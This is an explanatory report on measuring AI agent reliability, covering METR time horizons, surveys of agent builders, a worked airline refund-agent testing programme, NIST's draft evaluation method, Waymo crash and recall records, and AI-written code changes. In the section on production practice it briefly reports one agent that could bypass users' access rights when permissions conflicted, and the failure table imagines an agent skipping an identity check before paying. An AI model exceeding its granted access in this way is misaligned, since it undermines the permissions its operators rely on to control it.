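METR re-estimated Opus 4.6's time horizons as if the model had succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although these hypothetical results were strictly better than the real ones, the estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. Fitting other reasonable curves reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. If both extremes applied to Opus 4.6, the ratio of its 50% horizon to its 80% horizon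 would be about 3.5, lower than o3's.

The curve that best predicted results on unseen tasks gave every model the same slope. A shared slope makes the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons the same for all models, so both horizons must grow at the same rate. METR's data therefore fit a steady relationship between capability and reliability reasonably well, but they are too noisy to rule out that reliability is improving more slowly than capability.

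#### What the horizons can be trusted for

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that tasks get steadily harder for AI as they take people longer. They found that among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The 80% horizons of o3 and GPT-5 fall within this 2-to-30-minute range, where a slight change in ability can move the estimate by many minutes.

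Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. When they estimated each model's ability directly and rescaled the results, they got numbers almost identical to METR's horizons. METR's chart seems to track capability well even where its conversion into minutes is doubtful. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reached a similar view by allowing for errors in the human times. The rate of doubling changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error of plausible size could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

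METR gives two main reasons for not reporting a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and it is hard to measure how long humans take on those. The result would also depend heavily on the choice of method and on any faulty tasks left in the set. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, but that is an extrapolation from the 50% and 80% figures.

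The 50% horizon has also become uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated METR's measurements in November.

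*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes an update that includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that needs judgment. METR's staff did not find a single AI-designed evaluation useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

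### Horizons inside OpenAI and Google

In late 2026, OpenAI and Google published 80% horizons based on work inside their own companies, OpenAI in a report on how AI is speeding up its research and Google in the documentation for Gemini 4 Argon. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used an index of capability to estimate the 80% horizon that METR's method would give for the best models of September 2026. The estimate was 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's central figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios put the internal horizons at about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

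Part of the gap comes from comparing the companies' models with the best available anywhere. When Naam instead estimated METR horizons for the models the companies had measured, the ratios were 33 and 41. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart would predict.

Some of the difference comes from METR's tasks, which it describes as self-contained and markable by software, while a researcher's request may be vague and its result hard to judge. METR found that agents' performance dropped substantially when people assessed the work as a whole. METR also measures a task's length by how long it takes people who are new to the project. An employee who knows the code might need ten minutes for a job that would take a newcomer several hours, so the company would count it as a much shorter task.

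Naam also discusses the objection that some of the companies' tasks may be impossible. Impossible tasks could greatly shorten the 80% horizon, so a short internal horizon can reflect the requests as well as the agent. If 15% of requests at every length cannot be done, an agent must succeed on about 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With a curve as steep as GPT-5's, that would make the 80% horizon between five and six times shorter. If more than 20% were impossible, no model could have an 80% horizon, however capable it was.

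The reason an agent fails may not matter much to someone who has to rely on it. A vague request that ends in a useless answer still wastes an employee's time, and a benchmark that excludes such requests overstates how often the agent can work unsupervised. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's capability index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

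### Would near-perfect accuracy be enough?

Some people think that separate measures of reliability will be needed only temporarily, because an agent that is right often enough has little room to be inconsistent. If an agent succeeds on a share a of all runs, the average chance that two runs of the same request disagree is at most 2a(1 − a), which is 18% at an accuracy of 90% and 0.2% at 99.9%. An agent with 99.9% accuracy could also claim complete confidence every time and overstate its accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. If the accuracy figure covers realistic wording and tool faults, poor robustness cannot do much harm either.

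Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan accept this argument for high-stakes autonomous work only at accuracies of 99.9% or more, and they doubt that agents are on course to reach that level. Current results are far below it. The strongest setup in Bi and colleagues' experiment was right 88.9% of the time, and even on the deliberately simple questions of *Humanity's First Exam*, the leading models missed 2% to 4%.

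METR's trend supports a more optimistic forecast. With a slope like GPT-5's, each doubling of the time horizon multiplies the odds of success on a task of fixed length by about 1.76. An agent that completes 90% of half-hour jobs has odds of 9 to 1. Reaching 99.9%, or odds of 999 to 1, would take slightly more than eight doublings. Newsroom America gives METR's earlier pace as one doubling every four months. At that pace, the improvement would take less than three years.

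That forecast assumes the failure rate can keep falling toward zero. METR also tried a curve that caps the success rate at 99.5%, a figure based on research suggesting that people fail trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts. This curve predicted unseen results about as well as the original. If it is right, no agent will reach 99.9% on tasks of any length, even as its 50% horizon keeps doubling. METR cannot determine which curve is right from the available data, because the two differ mainly in a range where it has too few tasks. The cap could also rise as models improve.

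Human error also weakens the redundancy argument. Organisations rely on staff who never reach 99.9% accuracy, and manage their mistakes with second signatures, refund limits and records. An agent that made half as many mistakes as those staff could work under the same arrangements long before it was accurate enough to work without them.

Even 99.9% accuracy would not be enough to show that a system is dependable. An airline with a million requests a year would still get 1,000 wrong, and these might all come from passengers with one rare type of fare, who would get the wrong answer every time. Accuracy also counts a refund that is $5 short and a deleted bookings database as one error each. The airline would still need useful confidence scores and records, and it would need about 3,000 test runs without an error to confirm the 99.9%.

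## How organisations test agents, from surveys and published practice

Testing an agent thousands of times before release would be unusual. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams whose agents were serving real users for *Measuring Agents in Production*. Fifteen had no standard set of test tasks with expected answers, and instead compared versions on live users, asked experts for feedback and monitored the agents in use.

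### What the builders of agents report

The researchers, led from the University of California, Berkeley, held the interviews between April and November 2025. They also collected 306 survey responses from people who build agents, and based their main results on the 86 that described systems in production or in a pilot. Every question was optional, so most results rest on fewer than 86 answers.

| Survey result | Share | People who answered |
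|---|---|---|
| Agent takes at most ten steps before a person steps in | 68% | 60 |
| Agent takes fewer than five steps | 47% | 60 |
| People check the agent's work | 74% | 31 |
| Another model judges the agent's work | 52% | 31 |
| Fixed rules check the agent's work | 42% | 31 |
| "Core technical performance" is the biggest challenge | 38% | 29 |

The survey is weak evidence for the researchers' conclusion that reliability is the top difficulty. Only 11 of the 29 respondents (38%) ranked that category first, and it combined reliability with scalability, response time and computing resources. Even if the 29 had been a random sample of builders, the true share could be anywhere from about 23% to 56%. The interviews are better evidence because teams described specific problems, such as mistakes that became more common as tasks grew more complex.

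In the survey, 74% of respondents used human checking, but they could choose several methods, so the figure does not show how many relied mainly on it. All the interviewed teams that used a model as a judge also had people review some of the work. Two of these teams sent experts the answers with low confidence scores and a random sample of the rest.

Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams had fixed their agents' main steps in advance. For example, an agent for insurance approvals always looks up the patient's coverage, checks whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifies risks. It carries out each step on its own but cannot change the order.

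Melissa Pan's team concludes that builders achieve reliability through the design of the whole system rather than through better models. That fits the measured effects of workflows and checks, but the survey covers only agents that reached users, and builders of failed agents may have been just as cautious. The step limits date from 2025, and builders may have loosened them now that models can work unaided for much longer.

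*How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) provides a partial update from February to May 2026, based on 20 people who build software-engineering agents. Their six main difficulties included test results they could not trust and agents that became unstable when the underlying model changed. Fifteen of the 20 came from large technology companies. All of them described agents they had built or released themselves, which may have made their accounts more flattering.

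### What users complain about

For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, a version of Claude interviewed 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries in December 2025. Claude then sorted their answers. The most common concern was unreliability, which included made-up facts, false citations and the burden of checking, at 26.7%, followed by jobs and the economy at 22.3%. People raised 2.3 concerns on average, and for many of them unreliability was not the main one.

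In a separate count, 37% of respondents described unreliability as an obstacle to good decisions, and 79% of that group had encountered it themselves. Nearly half of the lawyers had encountered it.

The random error in the 26.7% is only about 0.3 percentage points, but a large sample does not correct for who chose to take part. People whom AI failed badly may have stopped using Claude, which would make the figure too low for everyone who has tried AI. Regular users also encounter more mistakes than people who rarely use AI, which would make the figure too high for the general public. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans at about the same time and found that their most common fears were job loss (64%) and dependence on AI for thinking (56%). The two studies asked different questions, so differences between their respondents explain at most part of the contrast.

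A survey of self-selected respondents can show that a problem exists, what it is like and how people cope with it, but not how common it is. Melissa Pan's team likewise asks readers not to treat its percentages as fixed estimates for all agents.

### A model upgrade, step by step

Pan, Hong and Xie adapt the routine that engineers use for physical equipment. An organisation defines failures and their severity, lists the ways the system can fail, tests it under stress, monitors it after release, records failures and corrections, and retests after changes.

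Suppose the airline uses Agent A and has its staff handle partly used tickets, the 10% of requests that the agent always gets wrong. With a newly released model, the agent handles partly used tickets correctly but always miscalculates refunds on tickets bought partly with vouchers. Those refunds make up another 4% of requests, and the agent got them right with the old model.

The agent's success rate on all requests rises from 90% to 96%. But if the airline swaps the models and changes nothing else, its customers get worse service, because staff still take the partly used tickets and the agent now gets 4 of every 90 remaining requests wrong, up from none. The airline does not know about the vouchers yet, and the programme has to find them.

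#### Defining failures and listing their causes

The airline first decides what counts as a failure and how severe each kind is. Paying $5 too little might be minor, refusing a valid claim serious, and paying a stranger critical. Pan, Hong and Xie's measure of risk, like the Princeton safety score, multiplies the chance of a violation by its average severity. An agent that overpays by $25 on one request in 100 loses an average of $250 per thousand requests. An agent that pays $1,000 to a stranger once in 2,000 requests loses an average of $500 per thousand, although it fails only a twentieth as often.

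The next step is a table that engineers call a failure mode and effects analysis. It lists each way the system could fail, with its causes, a warning sign and a control. These rows adapt entries from Pan, Hong and Xie's table to the upgrade:

| Possible failure | How the new model could cause it | Warning sign | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts depend on wording | It interprets the old instructions differently | Rewording a request changes the verdict | Require the facts of each case in a fixed format |
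| Misplaced confidence | Its scores run higher than the old model's | Wrong refunds with high confidence | Recalculate the threshold for sending cases to staff |
| Trouble with tools | It formats tool calls differently | More tool errors and longer runs | Stop after a set number of failed calls |
| Unauthorised payment | It skips the identity check | A payment with no recorded check | Have separate software refuse such payments |

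Some failures cannot be traced to a single faulty part. In an example from Pan, Hong and Xie, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. Testing each part separately could miss this, so the analysis also has to cover what passes between the parts and between the agent and people.

#### Tests before release

A regression suite is a fixed set of tasks that testers rerun after every change to find anything that has stopped working. Suppose the airline's suite contains 200 past requests with known answers, and eight of them involve vouchers. The airline runs each request five times with each model. The old model passes every run of the voucher requests, but the new one fails them all. The new model still has a higher total score, so the airline finds the problem only if it compares the models request by request.

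Repeated runs help distinguish real changes from bad luck. If an agent has a 1% chance of failing any run, about ten of the 200 requests will fail once in five runs, but the chance that even one request fails more than once is less than one in five. The airline could therefore investigate requests that fail at least twice and rerun those that fail once. Five runs can still miss a moderate decline, because a request that now fails 20% of the time has only about a 26% chance of failing at least twice.

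A random sample of 200 requests would almost certainly include some with vouchers, but it has a 37% chance of missing a type that makes up 0.5% of requests. Testers should therefore deliberately add rare types of request where mistakes would have serious consequences. Pan, Hong and Xie extend this idea to accelerated testing, which concentrates on conditions likely to cause failures. Testers can give the agent more cases than it would normally handle, give it harder or corrupted inputs, or disrupt its environment.

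Rewording tests change how the input is phrased. The airline might take 40 requests, write each in five ways and run every version five times. If the five runs of each version agree with one another but the verdict differs between versions, the wording is responsible. If runs of the same version disagree, at least some of the variation is due to chance.

In fault injection, testers deliberately make tools fail, as the Princeton team did with timeouts and server errors. Testers can also make a tool return a wrong value, which can be harder for an agent to notice. For example, a fare database that returns a plausible but wrong price gives no error message. When testing the model upgrade, they should include a payment that goes through without a confirmation, to check whether the new model pays twice. Pan, Hong and Xie cite experiments by Tan and colleagues in which reliability depended on the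 software around the agent as well as on the model.

#### The release threshold

A release threshold is the result a new version must achieve before it goes live. The airline should set the threshold before testing, or it will be tempted to accept whatever the new model scores.

The required score must be higher than the success rate the airline wants to guarantee. To show with 95% confidence that an agent succeeds at least 95% of the time, the airline can accept at most eight failures in 300 randomly chosen requests, a score of 97.3%. An agent with a true success rate of 96% would pass this test only about 15% of the time. With 3,000 requests at the same confidence level, it would pass about 80% of the time. Critical failures need their own threshold, since a payment to a stranger should block the release even if the average score is excellent.

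In this case, the airline decides to send voucher requests to staff and let the agent handle partly used tickets. Staff then receive 4% of requests instead of 10%. The airline reruns the suite with the new rule before releasing anything.

#### Gradual rollout

Past requests cannot cover everything customers will ask, so software companies often release a new version to a few users first. The airline could first have the new agent decide live requests without making any payments, and compare its decisions with the old agent's. It could then give the new agent 5% of requests and raise the share if nothing goes wrong, keeping the old agent ready to take over.

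A small rollout limits the damage but makes rare failures slower to find. If the airline receives 1,000 requests a day, a 5% rollout covers 50 of them. A failure that affects one request in 200 would then take 12 days to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once. After a full release, it would affect about five customers a day. Returning to the old version stops further mistakes but does not recover refunds already paid.

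#### Monitoring and drift

An agent's success rate can fall after release even if the airline changes nothing, which engineers call drift. For instance, a strike may bring in unfamiliar claims, or the provider may update the model.

Pan, Hong and Xie recommend monitoring both inputs and outputs. Software can convert requests into sets of numbers that represent their meaning, then test whether recent requests differ from earlier ones. This would detect a surge in strike claims but wouldn't show whether the agent was handling them badly. To judge that, the airline needs to know how often staff reverse the agent's decisions.

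A slow decline in an agent's performance may become visible only over several days. Suppose an airline's staff check 100 random refunds a day and normally find two errors. The airline can use a standard method called the cumulative sum, which subtracts an allowance, here three, from each day's errors and adds the result to a running total that never goes below zero. The airline investigates when the total passes five. Errors of 4, 5, 4 and 5 on successive days bring the total to 1, 3, 4 and 6, so the alarm comes on the fourth day, although no single day stood out. A higher limit would cause fewer false alarms but give later warnings.

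There is no settled way to monitor deployed AI systems for drift. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists detecting drift as a challenge and the best frequency of monitoring as an open question. The report, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draws on three workshops and 87 papers. It describes six kinds of monitoring, which cover whether the system still works as intended, steady service, how people experience the system, security, legal compliance and large-scale effects on society. An airline that tracks only whether refunds are correct is doing only the first kind.

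#### Recording failures and retesting

When a failure gets through, the airline records its severity, cause and correction, along with the versions of the model, instructions and tools. Engineers call this a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system. The airline also has to record how many requests each version handled. The old model failed 12 times in 60,000 requests (0.02%) and the new model failed 6 times in its first 10,000 (0.06%), so the new model fails three times as often although it has half as many failures.

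Failures also come in clusters. One wrong fare rule at an airline can cause 40 wrong refunds in an afternoon, but these are not 40 independent pieces of evidence. Pan, Hong and Xie compare the variance in failure counts with what independent failures would produce, and widen the margin of error accordingly. If the variance is four times as large, the standard error doubles. An apparent improvement after a fix may then be too small to distinguish from chance.

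Each correction also needs testing. If the airline adds a sentence about vouchers to the agent's instructions, it should rerun the whole suite, because the sentence could affect how the model interprets everything else. It should also add to the suite any request that the agent handled wrongly in use.

Agents that learn while in use complicate this routine. If the refund agent keeps notes on past cases and consults them, its behaviour can change without anyone releasing a new version. Pan, Hong and Xie propose treating every lasting change an agent makes to itself as a new version to test and monitor, and having a person confirm the consequential ones.

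### NIST's draft method

NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) presents a draft method for designing tests of AI systems. NIST took comments on the draft until 6 October. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. An organisation builds its own assessment from "Events" and "Tools", which produce data on "Blocks" related to what it wants to measure.

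Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, describes the four stages. The airline's upgrade could go through them like this:

| Stage | What the airline might do |
|---|---|
| Articulate and organize | Decide that it wants to know whether customers in the same position get the same refund |
| Define and construct | Choose a rewording test and a trial with real customers, and define "the same position" |
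| Apply and measure | Run the test and the trial |
| Synthesize and interrogate | Work out which conclusions the results support, and notice that every test request was in English |

According to Marks, the draft warns about Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure can stop being a good one when it becomes a target. The airline's regression suite has this weakness. If developers adjust the instructions until all 200 requests pass, the score no longer indicates how well the agent will handle new requests. The airline can reduce the problem by hiding some requests from the developers. NIST recommends several complementary kinds of evaluation, including tests in real conditions.

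The draft does not list standard tests that every system must pass. Marks, a risk consultant, considers this a strength, because organisations can become good at proving that they completed an assessment without assessing the right risk. He accepts that auditors and regulators have good reason to want more uniformity. The flexibility also makes it harder for buyers to compare suppliers. Two suppliers could both truthfully say they followed the method even if one ran each task once and the other ran it a hundred times. An airline buying an agent would have to ask each supplier what it tested, what it left out and how closely the tests resembled the airline's own requests.

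### Where practice departs from the advice

Microsoft tells developers to define an agent's business value and set targets first, then test the whole system and its parts under expected and unexpected use. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry group, focuses on permissions. Its guide *How to build reliable AI agent systems for production* recommends giving an agent authority for one specific action, such as updating one customer's record, and having that authority expire afterwards. If something goes wrong, there is then a record of exactly what the agent was allowed to do.

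The teams that Melissa Pan and colleagues interviewed had done more to restrict their agents than to test them. Six let their agents read data but not change it, three ran them in isolated environments, and one put its own software between the agent and the live tools. Another gave its agent the user's access rights, but the agent could bypass them when tools and documents had conflicting permissions. Only five teams had built test sets. In the survey, 39% of those who answered had compared their agent with the software or people that would otherwise do the work.

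Teams may lack test sets for practical reasons. In regulated fields with no public data, teams spent months collecting and labelling examples. One company customised its agent for each client, so no single test set would suit them all. Another, which handled insurance, might learn of a wrong decision only through a financial loss or a delay to a patient's treatment approval. An airline's refund agent is easier to test because the airline has years of settled claims.

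In practice, some teams kept an old model running alongside the new one because instructions and tests built around the old model's behaviour stopped working after an upgrade. This postpones the retest that Pan, Hong and Xie call for, but only until the provider withdraws the old model. Many teams also avoided training models on their own data, partly because they would have to repeat the training for every new version.

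The survey did not cover auditability separately, so its rankings do not clearly show how much auditability concerned the builders. It included accountability under transparency and governance, which one respondent in 29 ranked as the biggest challenge. But it included tracking models, data and settings for audits under data and model integrity, which was among the next most prominent difficulties after technical performance.

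Most of these arrangements depend on a person to catch the agent's mistakes, so the reviewer's accuracy matters as much as the agent's. If an agent is wrong 10% of the time and the reviewer catches 80% of its errors, 2% of customers get a wrong answer. If the reviewer gets used to approving and catches only half of the errors, the figure rises to 5%. An airline could test for this by planting wrong refunds, with payment disabled, among the real ones and counting how many the reviewer approves.

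## Records and incidents from systems in use

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the exposure, meaning the number of miles, requests or code changes in which a failure could have occurred. If an airline plants 50 wrong refunds to test its reviewer and the reviewer stops 40, the airline knows that the reviewer catches about 80% of them. If it only hears of one wrong refund that got through, it knows that the reviewer can miss one but not how often this happens.

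In January 2026 in Santa Monica, a driverless car from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, hit a schoolchild, who reported minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, is investigating the cause. One collision cannot show how often Waymo's cars hit pedestrians, so a rate has to come from the company's mileage record, which lists about seven crashes that injured pedestrians. Human drivers covering the same distance would have had about 93.

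### How far a car must drive to prove itself

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, asked how many miles would demonstrate that self-driving cars are no deadlier than human drivers. In the United States, 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven. By the 3/n rule, n miles without a death show with 95% confidence that the death rate per mile is below about 3/n. Matching the human rate therefore takes

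n ≈ 3.00 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years.

Even a car twice as safe as human drivers has only a 22% chance of passing the test by covering 275 million miles without a death, and one exactly as safe as human drivers has a 5% chance. After one death, the distance needed to pass rises to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

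Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, at 77 per 100 million miles, so the same calculation gives less than four million miles for injuries. A fleet can therefore show that it injures fewer people long before it can show that it kills fewer.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence before the public started using the cars. However, RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) points out that cars released before that evidence is available might improve faster and save more lives overall, although a bad crash could turn the public against them.

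### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo has now driven almost as far as the calculation requires. By the end of June 2026 its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same places:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
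|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

The first row is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with the 58 that human drivers would have had. Waymo publishes no separate comparison for deaths, because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result.

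Reaching 275 million miles would not be enough to establish how Waymo's death rate compares with that of human drivers. Kalra and Paddock's figure assumes no deaths, and the national death rate includes rural roads and freeways, while Waymo's comparison covers only city streets. In August 2026 a Waymo was involved in a fatal crash in Dallas. Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*, describes the crash as not the robotaxi's fault. The human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles counts every death regardless of fault, so a fair comparison would have to include this one.

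#### How the comparison works

Waymo calculates human crash rates from police reports and official mileage estimates for the same counties. It gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, since crashes are more common in dense areas.

It also counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide with each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi that collides with another car after 100 miles has the same record as each of these drivers, but it would look twice as dangerous if it were compared with the figure of one crash in 200 miles.

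Because human drivers do not report every crash to the police, Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported and raises the human crash rate to match. Without this correction, its reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo said in September 2026 that at least 841 people had avoided injuries. That number is the difference between the actual crashes and the corrected human estimate, and it falls to about 510 without the correction. The airbag figures show an 82% reduction without any such correction, so the main finding does not depend on the correction.

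#### An independent check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, made its own comparison of Waymo's cars and human drivers, using crash reports from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles.

Companies have to report even minor crashes, unlike most human drivers. The IIHS researchers therefore selected, from 736 reports by several companies, the 22% that an ordinary person would probably have reported to the police, though others might have selected differently. The result also rests on only 64 driverless Waymo crashes, and it varies by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

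Waymo's own figures show 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. This is compatible with the figure for all police-reported crashes, because most of those crashes injure nobody. On injuries alone, IIHS found an 81% reduction across all four cities, almost the same as Waymo's. The cars seem to be better at avoiding harmful crashes than minor ones.

IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because the law does not require companies to disclose how far their cars drive and only Waymo does so voluntarily. IIHS also found 50 reportable crashes involving Cruise cars and 10 involving Zoox cars, but without mileage figures, outsiders cannot tell whether either number is high for the distance driven.

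#### What critics say

Analysts cited by Quartz object to Waymo's comparison with human drivers because its cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. The crash figures for human drivers also include drunk and exhausted drivers and old cars, so they reflect the traffic around Waymo's cars rather than a careful driver in a new car. Waymo acknowledges that its comparison does not account for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

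A more serious weakness for anyone deciding whether to trust the current cars is that the 271 million miles combine every version of Waymo's software and hardware. Waymo replies that splitting the record would leave too few crashes in each part, and that recent versions account for most of the miles. Both points are fair, but a flaw in a recent update could still go unnoticed in an average over several years.

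The improvement also varies by crash type. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes at intersections, while human drivers would have had 404. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with an expected 169 for human drivers, and these make up almost half of their remaining injury crashes.

### Recalls for repeated mistakes

Crash rates leave out mistakes that happen to hurt nobody. Waymo's cars run on a small number of software versions, so when one car makes a mistake, others are likely to repeat it. In the twelve months to November 2026 the company issued at least five recalls, each for one kind of mistake:

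| Recall | Mistake | Vehicles | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Passing stopped school buses | 3,067 | New software |
| May 2026 | Driving into standing water on faster roads | 3,791 | Limits on where and when the cars drive |
| June 2026 | Entering freeway construction zones | Thousands | A halt to freeway driving, then new software |
| November 2026 | Entering and staying in closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | Remedy still in development |
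| November 2026 | Not staying stopped for police hand signals | 4,488 | New software, according to one report |

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives the count as 4,488, which covers all of Waymo's driverless vehicles. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, an entry in a registry of AI incidents, cites another report that gives the count as 3,871.

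Waymo's cars might slow down at a flooded road and then drive into the water anyway, according to NHTSA (2026), the federal road safety regulator. Waymo could not yet correct this, but it knew when and where it was likely to happen. According to NHTSA's recall file, the company stopped its cars from driving in those conditions from 20 April. This resembles how the airline handles Agent A, the refund agent that always fails on partly used tickets.

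#### School buses

Repeated mistakes can be hard to fix. According to The Robot Report, the school district in Austin, Texas, listed 19 occasions in one school year when a Waymo vehicle illegally passed a stopped school bus. Waymo said it had finished installing corrected software by 17 November 2025.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes another such incident on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car then sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

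The software recognised a doubtful case and referred it to a person, as an operator would want from a predictable system, but the person then made the mistake. Better software might not have needed to refer the case, and a rule that keeps the car waiting while the stop arms are out would also have helped. Investigators could separate the two causes because they had video of the street and a record of the software's question and the person's answer. The video alone would have shown only a robotaxi that stopped and then drove on.

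In November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the December recall had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the known incidents happened after the corrected software was in place. The correction therefore did not end the problem, but this does not show that the problem got worse, because the period after the correction was much longer and nobody has published how many stopped school buses the cars met. Human drivers may do no better, since five other vehicles passed the same bus that January morning.

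#### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's freeway recalls have a similar history. In spring 2026, its cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into construction zones several times (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). According to its filing with NHTSA, Waymo took its cars off freeways, began updating the software on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June.

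By November, three Waymos had entered restricted construction zones near Burlingame, California, on separate occasions, and a fourth had tried to get past a police car that was slowing traffic. The state barred the company from its freeways, and Waymo announced the two November recalls within days of the ban (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). The company said that nobody had reported a collision or injury from the closed-lane problem. The June update may have failed, or the new cases may have a different cause. The fleet has excellent crash rates on city streets, but it kept making the same kind of mistake on roads that those rates do not cover.

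### Disengagements per mile

Self-driving cars crash so rarely that engineers often study disengagements, which are more common. A disengagement occurs when a car leaves autonomous mode, usually because a safety driver takes over. California required companies testing self-driving cars to report each one. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 disengagements from December 2017 to November 2019.

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Change in the rate per month |
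|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8% |

Waymo had by far the most disengagements but the lowest rate, because its cars drove about 2.7 million miles while Zoox's drove only about 100,000. Ranking the companies by number of disengagements would almost reverse their ranking by rate.

Waymo's downward trend is uncertain because its monthly counts varied about twice as much as they would if the events were independent. After Pan and colleagues widened the margin of error to allow for this, the decline was too small to distinguish from no change, so they recommend continuing to monitor Waymo without claiming progress. The declines at Cruise and Pony AI remained clear. At Cruise's pace, the rate would fall by 58% in a year.

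Counting disengagements is an imperfect substitute for counting crashes. A nervous safety driver takes over more often than a relaxed one, and the count misses any dangerous moment in which nobody took over. But the method is easy to apply to software agents. An airline could divide the number of its agent's blocked payments by the number of requests and track the rate from month to month.

### Twice as many code changes

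*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed changes to a program) at one company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told developers to double their output with AI. By April 2026 the average had risen from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests a month, and AI was writing about 90% of them. The researchers cannot say exactly how much of the increase AI caused, but their estimates range from a factor of about 1.5 to the full 2.09.

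The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. If the extra changes had been much worse, developers should have had to undo more of them. Because this measure accounts for the number of changes, it is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality.

Even at a constant failure rate, more work produces more failures. The company's number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level. If 2% of changes are reverted, 1,000 changes a month produce 20 reverts and 3,100 produce 62.

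Counting reversions also misses several kinds of failure. Developers often repair a faulty change with another change and leave the first in place. He et al. found that, in the two weeks after an AI-written change, the developer who submitted it was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. But they could not tell whether a fix concerned the same code. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times while all changes grew 1.8 times, and the extra fixes could have been for old mistakes or new ones.

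Other faults do not lead to a reversion because nobody has noticed them, and people at this company were reviewing code less closely. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%, while automated review rose from 19% to 84%. The same reversion rate could result from automated review catching faults before they did damage, or from it letting through faults that a person would have spotted and later reversed.

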